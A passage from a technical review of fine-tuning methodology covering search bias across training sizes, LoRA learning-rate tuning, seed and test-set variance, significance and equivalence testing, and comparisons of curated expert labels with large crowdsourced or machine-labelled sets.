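Small training runs take little compute, so researchers may try more settings on them. This biases the comparison if they choose the learning rate or checkpoint by its test score. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings with 500 examples and two with 100,000, all 22 models are equally good, and their test scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best score among the 20 will be 1.9 points too high, and the better score of the two will be 0.6 points too high. The smaller training set will appear 1.3 points better because the researcher tried more settings on it.

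Choosing settings on a validation set removes this bias, because a setting that was lucky on the validation examples is no more likely than others to be lucky on the test examples. The search should still be equally thorough at each size, because when settings differ in quality, trying 20 will usually find a better one than trying two.

Uddin and colleagues' study has a similar problem, which they disclose in detail. Their closed-form method went through eight versions, and they made some of the design decisions after seeing test results, whereas the fine-tuned models had one fixed procedure. With the largest training sets, the closed-form method scored 0.34 points higher than full fine-tuning on the 11 datasets that had influenced its design, but 0.39 points lower on the six new ones. The new datasets mostly have more classes, which may also have contributed to the reversal.

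### LoRA needs its own learning rates

With LoRA, a poorly chosen learning rate can easily lower accuracy more than a shortage of examples does. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested ordinary LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B at six learning rates within a tenfold range, and average accuracy varied from 61.1% to 77.6%. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. After tuning the rate for each of ten methods, including ordinary LoRA, they found that the best scores were within one or two percentage points of each other.

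The best learning rate also depends on the number of examples per update. With Gemma-3-1B on mathematics problems, Lee and colleagues got 20.0% accuracy using a rate of 0.0002 and 16 examples per update. With 128 examples per update, accuracy fell to 15.9% at the same rate but returned to 20.3% at a rate about five times higher. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that the best rate rises and then falls as the number of examples per update grows. A researcher who matches the number of updates by putting fewer examples in each one therefore needs to retune the learning rate.

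The best learning rate may also depend on run length. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, with preliminary evidence that the ratio was nearer 15 for runs of under about 100 updates. The proposed explanation is that one of LoRA's two added matrices starts at zero, so changes to the other have almost no effect until the first has grown. Short runs spend a larger share of their updates in this slow phase.

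With four passes and 64 examples per update, a training set of fewer than about 1,600 examples gets fewer than 100 updates. A LoRA learning rate tuned on the full pool may therefore be too low for the small subsets, which would make the curve steeper than it should be. It is still unclear how much this matters for a 500-example classifier, because Thinking Machines and Lee and colleagues worked mainly on reasoning, code and instruction following, with 10,000 examples or more. In Uddin and colleagues' classification runs, LoRA did best with the lower of its two rates in 55 of 96 cases and with the higher in the other 41, so using either rate throughout would have been the wrong choice in at least 41 cases.

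## Repeating runs and making the test set large enough

Two models fine-tuned on the same 500 examples with the same settings usually get different scores. Scores also change when the models are trained on a different 500 examples or tested on different items. A difference in score between two training-set sizes is informative only if it is larger than this variation, so anyone comparing sizes needs to know how large the variation is.

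### What a new seed changes

Some of the variation arises during training. The pretrained weights are the same in every run, but new weights, such as a classifier layer or one of LoRA's two added matrices, start at random values. The order of the examples is also random, and dropout switches off a random part of the network at each update. The rest of the variation comes from sampling, since the examples in the training and test sets are chosen by chance.

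Hardware can add variation even at a fixed seed, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. In *AQLoRA* (2026), three runs at the same seed had a standard deviation (s.d.) of 0.24 points, and six runs at different seeds had an s.d. of 0.25. Alderete and colleagues retrained one of their models at the same seed and got identical outputs on every test item, but they warn that other reruns may not match.

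Studies differ in what a new seed changes. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) notes that researchers often use one seed to control both the initial weights and the data order. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, kept the training examples fixed and let the seed change only the randomness of training. In Lucca's email study, a new seed also drew new subsets, except at the largest size, where both runs used the whole pool. Khan and Misri don't make clear whether a new seed draws new examples. They describe the subsets as nested within a seed, which suggests that it does, but they define seed spread as variation between runs on the same rows.

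The distinction matters because a learning curve is an average over many possible training sets. If every run uses the same 500 examples, a lucky 500 stays lucky however often the researcher repeats the run. With $D$ draws of the training set and $S$ runs on each, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{draw}}^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{D \times S} + \sigma_{\text{test}}^2.$$

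Suppose the choice of training examples contributes a standard deviation of 1.5 points, training contributes 1 point, and there is time for six runs. Ignoring uncertainty from the test set, the average of six runs on one training set has a standard error of 1.6 points. This falls to 1.1 points with two training sets and three runs on each, and to 0.7 points with six training sets and one run on each. It is therefore best to draw a new training set for every run, unless the aim is to find out where the variation comes from.

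Isolating the effect of one factor, such as data order, takes far more runs. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, used 1,000 labelled examples from each of seven text datasets. To measure the effect of data order, they tried ten orders while holding everything else fixed, then computed the standard deviation of the results. They repeated this for 100 settings of the other factors and averaged the standard deviations, for a total of 1,000 fine-tuning runs per factor on each dataset. For fine-tuned models, they found that data order and initial weights mattered less when there were more classes.

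### How far scores move between runs

Khan and Misri's ticket classifier had a standard deviation across seeds of 1.6 points with 20% of the pool, 0.7 with 50% and 0.1 with all of it. The first two figures come from two runs each, and a standard deviation estimated from two runs is almost useless. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation with 20% of the pool is 0.7 to about 50 points.

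The figure of 0.1 comes from four runs and is probably too low. On the seven individual tasks, the same runs had s.d.s between 0.6 and 2.3 points. If the tasks varied independently, the pooled score's s.d. would be about 0.8. In these four runs, gains on some tasks seem to have cancelled losses on others, and this might not happen in a fifth. On average, two full-data models gave different answers to 9.5% of the test items, even though their scores were almost identical.

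Much larger spreads have been known since 2020, when Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large many times on small datasets. Changing only the seed produced standard deviations of 6 to 10 points, as Alderete and colleagues report. A smaller model with a favourable seed could beat a larger one.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language-understanding tests. The table shows some of their results.

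| Task | Training examples | Mean accuracy (%) | S.d. over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 363,846 | 92.0 | 0.07 |
| MultiRC | 27,243 | 79.0 | 12.2 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 85.1 | 0.2 |
| RTE, SuperGLUE version | 2,500 | 69.6 | 18.2 |
| RTE, GLUE version | 2,490 | 84.0 | 0.5 |
| COPA | 400 | 73.2 | 12.8 |
| CB | 250 | 98.8 | 1.1 |

Smaller training sets did not reliably produce a larger spread here, and the correlation between training size and spread was only -0.25. The two RTE rows involve the same task and almost the same number of examples, but the listed learning rate was twice as high for the SuperGLUE version. Two runs at about 47% and three at about 84% would give exactly the mean and s.d. in the SuperGLUE row, so two runs probably failed and the other three did as well as those on the GLUE version.

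Failed runs are also the subject of Bui and Wang (2026), in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*. Bui and Wang traced the problem to updates in which the examples the model already gets right pull the weights one way, those it gets wrong pull them the other way, and the two cancel. Their remedy is to shrink the first group's contribution early in training:

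$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{m}\left(G_{\text{wrong}} + \frac{t}{T}\,G_{\text{right}}\right).$$

$G_{\text{wrong}}$ and $G_{\text{right}}$ are the summed gradients of the two groups in a batch of $m$ examples, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $t/T$ is the share of training completed. Over six tasks and ten seeds, the change cut RoBERTa-large's average s.d. from 11.1 points to 1.4 and raised its mean accuracy from 78.7% to 85.8%. The ordinary runs followed published advice for stable fine-tuning, including that of Mosbach and colleagues, but many still failed. Letting nine ordinary models vote gave 85.3% accuracy and an s.d. of 0.6 points, but took nine times the training.

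Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model that generates text, was much steadier to begin with, and its s.d. fell only from 2.4 to 2.2 points. LoRA and similar methods, which train fewer weights, reduced the spread in a test on COPA, but some runs still failed.

When some runs fail, the mean and standard deviation describe the results poorly. Reporting every score, or the number of failed runs and the median score of the rest, shows whether a smaller training set makes the successful runs worse or just makes more runs fail.

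### How many runs

With $R$ runs at each of two sizes and an s.d. of $s$ between runs, the smallest true difference that a comparison will detect four times in five is about

$$2.8 \times s \times \sqrt{2/R}.$$

If $s$ is 1.6 points, two runs per size can detect a difference of 4.5 points, five runs 2.8 and fifteen runs 1.6. A one-point difference takes about 40 runs per size. If $s$ is 0.7, eight are enough. (With few runs the formula is optimistic, because $s$ itself is uncertain.)

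Single runs fall far short of this standard. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation by Bouthillier and colleagues in which comparing one run of each method showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones. Single runs are still common. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used one fixed seed.

Showing that one method is more stable than another requires comparing their spreads, which takes even more runs. In *AQLoRA*, one method looked far less reproducible than another after three runs each, with 71 times the variance and a p-value of 0.03. The ratio fell to 1.9 after a fourth run of each and to 1.2 after six.

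### How many test items

Repeating runs does little about a test set that is too small, because every run takes the same test. For an accuracy of $p$ on $n$ items, the binomial standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. At 85% accuracy, 1,000 items give ±2.2 points.

A comparison of two models on the same items can be more precise, since the items that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. Let $b$ be the number of items that only the first model gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is

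$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If exactly one of the two models is correct on 10% of 1,000 items, $b + c$ is 100 and the standard error is about $\sqrt{100}/1000$, or 1 percentage point. The 95% interval is therefore about ±2 points. If each model were tested on a separate set of 1,000 items, the interval would be ±3.1 points.

| Test items | One model at 85% | Difference, models differ on 10% of items | Difference, models differ on 20% |
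|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | ±6.0 | ±5.3 | ±7.5 |
| 500 | ±3.1 | ±2.8 | ±3.9 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.0 | ±2.8 |
| 2,000 | ±1.6 | ±1.4 | ±2.0 |
| 5,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.9 | ±1.2 |

Khan and Misri's full-data models disagreed with each other about ten per cent of the time, so that is a realistic figure for planning. Models trained on much smaller sets will probably disagree more often.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it over a test that treats the two accuracies as unrelated. If the models are equally accurate, each item on which they differ is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

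$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\, 2^{-(b+c)}\right).$$

If one model alone is right on 45 test items and the other alone is right on 55, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.37. In a worked example in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the test would detect a real improvement only about a quarter of the time with 500 test items, but nearly 80% of the time with 2,000. A true difference of 2 percentage points between models that differ on 10% of items would produce roughly these figures.

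These calculations all compare two finished models. A significant result shows that one of them is better on items of this kind, but training both again might reverse the order. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that training contributed about twice as much variance as the choice of test items. For a claim about training-set sizes, adding the two variances is reasonable and slightly cautious. With 1,000 test items, 10% disagreement between the models, and five runs per size with a standard deviation of 1 point, this raises the standard error from 1.0 to 1.2 points.

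### One inbox and 135 test emails

Lucca's November 2026 study shows how these limits affect a carefully planned experiment. In earlier work on the same inbox, a logistic regression trained on about 200 labels had scored at least as well as every language model Lucca tried without fine-tuning. In the new study, Lucca tested whether a language model fine-tuned on the same labels would do better.

The models had to answer five questions about each email: its type, its urgency, whether it needed a reply, whether it needed action within 48 hours and whether it was noise. The inbox owner had labelled 722 emails. The test set contained 135 of them, and the training subsets of 50 to 587 emails came from the rest. Lucca trained LoRA matrices for two public models, Tev1-0.8B and Tev1-4B, for at most three passes, using a tenth of each subset to decide when to stop. Lucca used two seeds and trained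 the larger model at only three of the six subset sizes. The table shows mean accuracy on email type.

| Labels | Logistic regression | 0.8B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.526 | 0.533 |
| 50 | 0.681 | 0.493 | – |
| 100 | 0.704 | 0.674 | 0.696 |
| 200 | 0.741 | 0.704 | – |
| 300 | 0.733 | 0.778 | – |
| 400 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.778 |
| 587 | 0.733 | 0.741 | 0.767 |

Before any of these fine-tuning runs, Lucca registered five predictions, with thresholds that a script would later check:

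| Registered prediction | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The 4B model leads logistic regression on type by at least 3 points at every size from 300 labels | +2.6 at 400, +3.3 at 587 | Refuted |
| The fine-tuned type curve slows to under 1 point per 100 labels at 300–400 labels | The 0.8B model slowed at 300; the 4B model had too few sizes | Confirmed for the 0.8B model |
| The 0.8B model never beats logistic regression on type | It led by 4.5 points at 300, 3.3 at 400 and 0.7 at 587 | Refuted |
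| Calibration error on type stays below 10 points from 200 labels | The 0.8B model exceeded that at three of four sizes | Refuted |
| F1 for offers and for spam stays below 0.3 in every run | 7 of 36 fine-tuned results reached 0.3 | Refuted |

Registering the hypotheses prevented Lucca from choosing them after seeing the results, but the test set was still so small that one email changed the score by 0.74 points. The first prediction required a 3-point lead at 400 labels, or just over four emails, and failed because the 4B model led by an average of 3.5 emails. The third would have failed on a lead of a single email. "Refuted" here means that a score fell on the wrong side of a threshold, and a few different test emails could have changed that result.

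The 0.8B model's drop from 106 correct answers with 400 labels to 100 with all 587 is the easiest result to over-interpret. The 95% interval for logistic regression with all the labels is about 15 points wide (0.653 to 0.801) and contains every type score in the table from 100 labels upwards.

Overlapping intervals are a crude check when the models share a test set, so it is worth seeing what McNemar's test could show. Lucca doesn't report how many answers changed between the two sizes. If exactly six did, all for the worse, the p-value would be 0.03. With seven for the worse and one for the better, it would already be 0.07. If 20 answers changed, which is more plausible for two separately trained models, a split of 13 to 7 would give 0.26. (Each score averages two runs, so these figures are only a guide.)

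One other sign of a decline comes from a preliminary study, in which Lucca trained a general-purpose 4B model and scored it by cross-validation on all 722 emails. Its accuracy fell from 0.758 with 300 labels to 0.734 with all of them, a loss of about 17 emails. With a single run at each size, that drop could also be chance, and the emails are mostly the same ones, so it adds only a little evidence. If models disagree on 15% of emails, reliably detecting a 4.4-point fall would take a test set of about 600, which this inbox can't supply without using up the training pool.

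Results on the two rare classes were even less stable. The training pool held only seven offers and eight spam emails. With 400 labels, the 4B model scored a perfect F1 on spam in one run and zero in the other. Six of the seven results that reached an F1 of 0.3 were for spam, and both seeds reached it only with the 4B model and all the labels. The fine-tuned models may well have an advantage over logistic regression, which never predicted either class, but the test set contained only three emails from these classes, too few to measure that advantage. Lucca suggests that a new attempt would be worthwhile with at least 15 training examples of every class, class weights in the loss and a larger test set.

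The clearest pattern is that logistic regression scored higher than both language models at every training-set size, averaged over the three yes-or-no questions. With all the labels, it scored 0.931, against 0.904 and 0.899 for the language models. It also took under a millisecond per answer, compared with 306 and 1,681 milliseconds. Lucca recommends keeping logistic regression for this inbox.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "as good as"

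A test set that is too small will rarely show a significant difference between two models, even if one is better. Failing to find a difference therefore should not count as evidence that the models are equally good. If it did, researchers could show that 500 training examples are as good as 100,000 just by testing both models on 50 items.

To support a claim of "as good as", researchers have to state the largest acceptable loss of accuracy (the margin) in advance and show that the true loss is probably smaller. In the cases below, a model trained on a subset is 1 point less accurate than one trained on the full pool, the two differ on 10% of the items, and the margin is 2 points. Only the size of the test set changes.

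| Test items | Only subset model right | Only full-pool model right | McNemar p | 90% interval for the difference | Loss shown to be under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 | 11 | 0.82 | -4.7 to +2.7 | No |
| 1,000 | 45 | 55 | 0.37 | -2.6 to +0.6 | No |
| 5,000 | 225 | 275 | 0.03 | -1.7 to -0.3 | Yes |

With 200 items, the subset model could easily be 4 points worse, even though the p-value is 0.82. With 5,000 items, it is significantly worse but still good enough by the stated standard. Both can be true because McNemar's test checks for any difference, while the margin sets how large a difference must be to matter.

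The calculation uses a 90% interval because each end then corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level. An equivalence test requires both ends to lie inside the margin. A claim that less data is enough requires only the lower end to lie inside it, because the claim still holds if the smaller training set gives better results.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of test items, assuming that the models are truly equal:

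$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2,$$

where $d$ is the share of items on which they differ in correctness and $m$ is the margin. For 10% and 2 points, $n$ is 1,546. Singh presents this as the number that gives an equivalence test an 80% chance of success, but that holds only for the one-sided version. The chance that both ends fall inside the margin is about 60%, and raising it to 80% takes about 2,140 items. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples either number.

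Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Without one, the conclusion can depend on a margin chosen afterwards. Alderete and colleagues set a margin of ±2 points before comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning over 15 seeds each. Full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points, with a 90% interval from 1.17 to 2.95. The result was inconclusive because the interval extended on both sides of 2 points. They would have concluded that the methods were equivalent with a margin of 3 points, but not equivalent with a margin of 1 point. After they tuned both learning rates, LoRA led by 0.37 points, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.75, which shows equivalence at all three margins.

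That interval reflects variation between runs, all scored on the same 1,709 test items. Singh's formula instead covers the uncertainty from the choice of test items when the two models are fixed. A study that reports only one of these omits part of the uncertainty.

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two image classifiers, tests against a margin fixed in advance and also reports the smallest margin at which the test would have succeeded. This is worth copying because it lets readers with stricter requirements apply their own margin. Khan and Misri's model trained on 2,108 examples scored about the same as those trained on all 2,818. If the models differ on 10% of the 1,065 test items, the smallest loss that the test can rule out is about 1.5 points. The model trained on fewer examples would therefore pass with a 2-point margin and fail with a 1-point margin. This calculation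 doesn't account for variation between runs, and there was only one run with 2,108 examples.

### The best of several sizes

Researchers who measure a learning curve usually look for its highest point. Suppose that six training sizes are equally good and their measured scores vary independently by the same amount. Each size has a one-in-six chance of scoring highest, so some smaller size beats the largest five times in six. On average, the best of the five smaller sizes leads the largest by 1.16 times the s.d. of a score. If the s.d. is 2 points, that lead is 2.3 points, even though the amount of data makes no difference.

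Nested subsets and a shared test set make the scores correlated, which changes these figures somewhat. Real learning curves also tend to rise, but often too slowly near the end to stop a smaller set from scoring higher by chance. If the larger of two sets has a true score 1 point higher, and each measured score has independent noise with an s.d. of 1 point, the smaller set still scores higher 24% of the time.

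Lucca's curve has six training-set sizes. The 0.8B model was clearly worse with 50 or 100 labels, so at most the last three or four sizes could be tied. Even if only three were tied, one of the two smaller ones would score highest two times in three. A peak at 400 labels is therefore roughly what one would expect if the curve had gone flat.

Chance can also make more data look better. Hoque and Hossain fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model to pick the one true statement out of three about an image. They trained it on four nested sets at one seed and then repeated all four with three new seeds:

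| Training examples | Errors per 1,000 test items, original seed | Mean of three new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49 | 39.7 |
| 2,348 | 39 | 40.3 |
| 2,600 | 35 | 40.7 |
| 3,000 | 40 | 40.7 |

At the original seed, going from 2,000 to 2,600 examples fixed 20 errors and introduced 6 (McNemar p = 0.009). The improvement disappeared with the new seeds. Three seeds could have been too few to detect a small effect, and 600 more examples might not do much anyway, but the apparent reduction of 14 errors per 1,000 was clearly exaggerated.

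Hoque and Hossain compared 45 pairs of systems. Correcting for that number with the Holm method, which raises each p-value according to how many comparisons remain, changed the p-value from 0.009 to 0.234. The correction doesn't account for random variation between training runs. That requires new runs of the sizes that looked best, preferably with newly drawn training sets and with test items that weren't used to pick the winner. Naming the two sizes to compare before the first run avoids choosing them by their results.

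## Small expert-labelled sets against large crowdsourced sets

In August 2025, Krause and Chang of Google reported that classifiers trained on a few hundred expert-labelled ads performed as well as those trained on 100,000 crowdsourced labels, and in some cases much better. The two training sets differed greatly in composition as well as size. The experts labelled ads chosen by a selection procedure rather than at random, and about 40% of these broke the policy in question, compared with about 5% of the crowdsourced ones.

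### How the selection loop works

The aim is to recognise ads that break a content policy, such as one against clickbait. Fewer than 1% of the ads in production are clickbait, so experts reading random ads would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. Krause and Chang used active learning, in which a model helps to choose the examples that people label next:

1. A prompted model reads a description of clickbait and labels a large number of ads as clickbait or benign. It misses many real cases.
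2. A clustering program groups the ads labelled clickbait by similarity, then does the same for those labelled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may be confusing the two classes.
3. Within the overlapping clusters, the program finds pairs of ads that are close together but have different labels. If there are too many for the experts to read, pairs that represent a larger part of the collection take priority.
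4. Experts label these ads. A random split puts some of them in an evaluation set and the rest in the training set.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model on the training set, and the next round starts with the new model.

The loop ends when the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other, or when its agreement stops improving. Every model stopped improving before it reached the experts' level. The simpler of two tasks took six rounds and produced about 400 training ads and 250 evaluation ads. The harder one took five rounds and produced about 250 training ads and 150 evaluation ads.

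### The four comparisons

Krause and Chang fine-tuned two sizes of Gemini Nano on each task. They measured the models' agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, because even policy experts disagree about some ads and there is no certain right answer to score against.

| Task | Model size | Kappa, crowdsourced training set | Kappa, curated training set | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
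| Simpler | 1.8B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Simpler | 3.25B | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25B | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model's kappa rose by 56% on the simpler task and 65% on the harder one, closing 44% and 27% of the gap to the experts. The model was still slightly behind the crowd workers, whose labels for the curated ads agreed with the experts' with a kappa of 0.59 on the simpler task and 0.41 on the harder one.

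The gain on the harder task could partly be chance. With about 150 evaluation ads, a kappa of 0.38 has a standard error of roughly 0.08 (assuming the model, like the experts, labels 40% of the ads positive). If both models were scored on 150 ads, a gain of 0.15 would be about 1.3 standard errors. The gain of 0.20 on the simpler task is less likely to be chance, at about 2.5 standard errors. Krause and Chang report no repeated runs, and variation between runs would add some uncertainty to both gains.

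On the harder task, the smaller model reached a kappa of 0.13 with either training set. That is close to chance, so the model learned little from either set, and the tie is not evidence that 250 examples were enough.

### What changed besides the number of examples

| | Crowdsourced set | Curated set |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | About 100,000 | About 400 or 250 |
| Labellers | Crowd workers | Pairs of experts |
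| Choice of ads | Not stated | Similar ads that a model had labelled differently |
| Positive examples | About 5% | About 40% |
| Rounds of selection and training | None described | Five or six |
| Source of the evaluation ads | A different collection | The same batch |

Krause and Chang measured the crowd's agreement with the experts, 0.59 and 0.41, on the curated ads, which a model had trouble telling apart. People may find these ads hard too, so the crowd's labels could be much better on ordinary ads. Krause and Chang tested only two tasks, too few to support their claim that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to outperform crowdsourced data reliably, and their harder task showed a gain at 0.78.

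**Class balance.** As shown earlier, training on 5% positives and testing on 40% can greatly lower kappa by itself. Under the same idealised assumptions, correcting a crowd-trained model's odds would raise its kappa from 0.36 to about 0.68, above the curated model's 0.56. The real improvement would probably be smaller, since 0.68 also exceeds the crowd's own agreement with the experts. But the correction is easy to make, and without it nobody can say how much of the gain came from better labels. Class balance may not be the whole explanation, because the smaller model had the same change in balance and didn't improve, though a few hundred examples may have been too few for it.

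**Evaluation ads.** Unlike the crowd-trained models, the curated models had trained on other borderline ads from the same batch as the evaluation ads. The random split may also have separated some of the similar pairs. If it assigned ads individually rather than in pairs, about 62% of the evaluation ads had their partner in the training set. That would help the model when the experts gave both ads the same label and might hurt it when they didn't. The evaluation ads also determined when the loop stopped, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

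The experts labelled ads in repeated rounds, and each new model influenced which ads they saw next. The curated set was therefore adapted to the weaknesses of the model that would train on it, and a different model might gain less from the same ads.

### How large the reduction was

Going from 100,000 examples to 450 is a 222-fold reduction, and going to 250 is 400-fold. Krause and Chang describe these reductions as three orders of magnitude, which would be 1,000-fold. (They put the simpler task's training set at about 400 examples in one place and 450 in another.) The "10,000x" in their title refers to larger models in production, where they claim up to four orders of magnitude less data with no loss of quality. They give no dataset sizes or scores for those models, so outsiders can't check the claim.

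The number of positive examples fell much less. The crowdsourced set had about 5,000, while the curated sets had about 160 and 100, which is 31 and 50 times fewer. When one class is rare, the model often has too few examples of it, so comparing the number of positive examples may be fairer.

The cost of labelling also fell less. Including the evaluation ads, the experts labelled about 650 ads for the simpler task and 400 for the harder one. Two experts rated each ad, so they made at least 1,300 and 800 judgements respectively. The curated sets were therefore cheaper only if an expert judgement costs less than about 77 times as much as a crowdsourced label on the simpler task, or 125 times on the harder one. Most expert labour would cost far less than that.

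### What the result supports

For a team in Google's position, the result is useful. With an existing crowdsourced set, a prompted model and a few experts, the team could probably build a better 3.25B classifier for borderline ads by having the experts label several hundred selected ones. The experiment doesn't show that the new classifier is better on ordinary ads, and it doesn't show that most of the 100,000 crowdsourced labels were unnecessary. A few more training sets would separate the possible causes:

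| Extra training set | What it would test |
|---|---|
| About 450 random crowdsourced ads | Whether the other 99,550 improved the model at all |
| The crowdsourced set, rebalanced to 40% positives | How much of the gain comes from class balance |
| The curated ads with their crowdsourced labels | How much comes from the experts' judgement |
| Random ads with expert labels and 40% positives | How much comes from choosing confusing pairs |

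All of these models would need to be tested on the same ads. The rebalanced crowdsourced set would still be large, with all 5,000 positives and 7,500 of the negatives. Training on the curated ads with their crowdsourced labels should need no new labelling, because Krause and Chang already compared the crowd's labels with the experts' on those ads.

The random expert-labelled set takes the most work to build, because at 1% positives, experts would have to read about 16,000 random ads to find 160 positives. It would take less work to draw ads at random from those the prompted model classified as clickbait and from those it classified as benign, until 40% of the expert labels are positive. This version still uses the model to help find positives and drops only the search for similar pairs.

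### Wrong labels against fewer labels

Researchers can test the effect of label quality by deliberately corrupting some of the labels in a single training set. Khan and Misri did this with the ticket classifier Laya. In some runs, they randomly changed a share of the labels to another option. In one run, they changed each chosen label to the wrong option that Laya was most likely to confuse with the right one, such as relabelling login problems as password problems. They left the test labels unchanged.

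| Wrong labels | Training examples | Accuracy (%) | Loss (points) | Clean examples that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,818 | 86.9 | – | – |
| 10%, random | 2,818 | 86.7 | 0.2 | – |
| 20%, random | 2,818 | 83.5 | 3.4 | About 1,098 |
| 40%, random | 2,818 | 78.1 | 8.7 | – |
| 20%, easily confused options | 2,818 | 79.4 | 7.4 | About 455 |
| 20%, random | 1,413 | 79.7 | 5.6 | About 481 |

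Random errors in 10% of labels caused no detectable loss, although the 95% interval allows for a loss of up to 1.7 points. At 20%, errors between easily confused options caused more than twice the loss that random errors did. A likely reason is that these errors are concentrated on fewer wrong labels. On the task with twelve support topics, random errors spread a topic's wrong labels over the other eleven, so each wrong label appears on less than 2% of the topic's examples and the right label still stands out. When all the errors go to one other topic, that wrong label appears on 20% of the examples.

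Wrong labels hurt performance more than missing labels would have. With 20% errors, about 2,270 of the 2,818 labels were correct, but the model performed only as well as it would have with about 1,100 clean examples, or 455 when the errors involved easily confused options. Finding and deleting wrong labels could therefore help more than collecting new ones. The same error rate lowered performance more in the smaller set (5.6 points against 3.4), which supports Krause and Chang's view that a set of a few hundred examples needs very good labels.

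These exchange rates are rough because each noisy run used a single seed and the last column depends on a curve fitted to the clean results. Artificial errors may also differ from real ones, which people tend to make on difficult texts. Khan and Misri have a little evidence on this from the second language model that relabelled their test items. It disagreed with the original label on 33 multiple-choice items. It picked the easily confused option on 11 to 18 of these, depending on the method of calculation, compared with about nine expected by chance. Real disagreements may therefore be closer to the more harmful kind.

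Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, use a formula that helps to explain when extra examples can make up for bad labels:

$$\text{error} \approx \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat{P})\right].$$

$P$ is the true probability of each label for a given text, $P_S$ is the probability that the labeller assigns that label, and $\hat{P}$ is the trained model's estimate. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. More examples bring $\hat{P}$ closer to $P_S$ but don't change the distance between $P_S$ and $P$.

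Random errors increase that distance too, but a model with enough examples can still learn the right label if it is the most common one for each kind of text. If a labeller makes the same mistake on the same kind of text every time, adding more of their labels only reinforces the mistake.

Lu and Smith fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same texts with human labels and with labels from the language model Qwen2.5-7B. On film reviews, accuracy was 93.8% with human labels and 93.0% with the model's. The difference was far larger on harder and less balanced tasks. With the model's labels, macro-F1 fell from 79.4 to 60.6 on political manifestos and from 75.2 to 56.5 on offensive tweets, partly because Qwen2.5 made many of its errors on the rare classes. Scores also levelled off earlier with the model's labels, which is consistent with the formula. Qwen2.5-7B was released in 2024, and labels from newer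 models would probably lead to smaller losses.

### A few human labels against many machine labels

*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, from October 2026, is the most direct recent test of label quality against quantity. The task is to decide whether a tweet contains concrete information about a cyber threat. Two cybersecurity annotators labelled 2,000 tweets, agreeing with a kappa of 0.89, and Llama-3.3-70B labelled 11,451 others. Four encoders pretrained on security texts were then fine-tuned on each set. The scores are average F1 over five seeds on 400 human-labelled test tweets.

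| Encoder | 1,497 human labels | 1,497 machine labels | 11,451 machine labels | Human and machine labels together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-BERT | 95.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| CySecBERT | 95.1 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| SecRoBERTa | 93.5 | 90.2 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
| SecureBERT 2.0 | 94.7 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 94.5 |

The human labels beat even the full machine-labelled set by 1.1 to 2.3 points. Almost three doublings of the machine-labelled set added 0.7 to 2.2 points. If scores kept rising at the same rate per doubling, SecRoBERTa would need about 31,000 machine-labelled tweets to match the human labels, and CTI-BERT would need nearly 8 million.

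Adding the machine labels to the human ones lowered the average score of three encoders and raised only SecRoBERTa's. Machine labels made up 88% of the combined set, so they may have outweighed the better human labels. Giving each human label more weight in the loss might have helped.

The human labels had some advantages besides accuracy. The researchers removed 103 tweets from the training and test data because the annotators disagreed on them. This left fewer ambiguous tweets in the human-labelled training set, whereas Llama's set kept them all. The same two annotators also labelled the test tweets, so encoders trained on their labels could learn their conventions.

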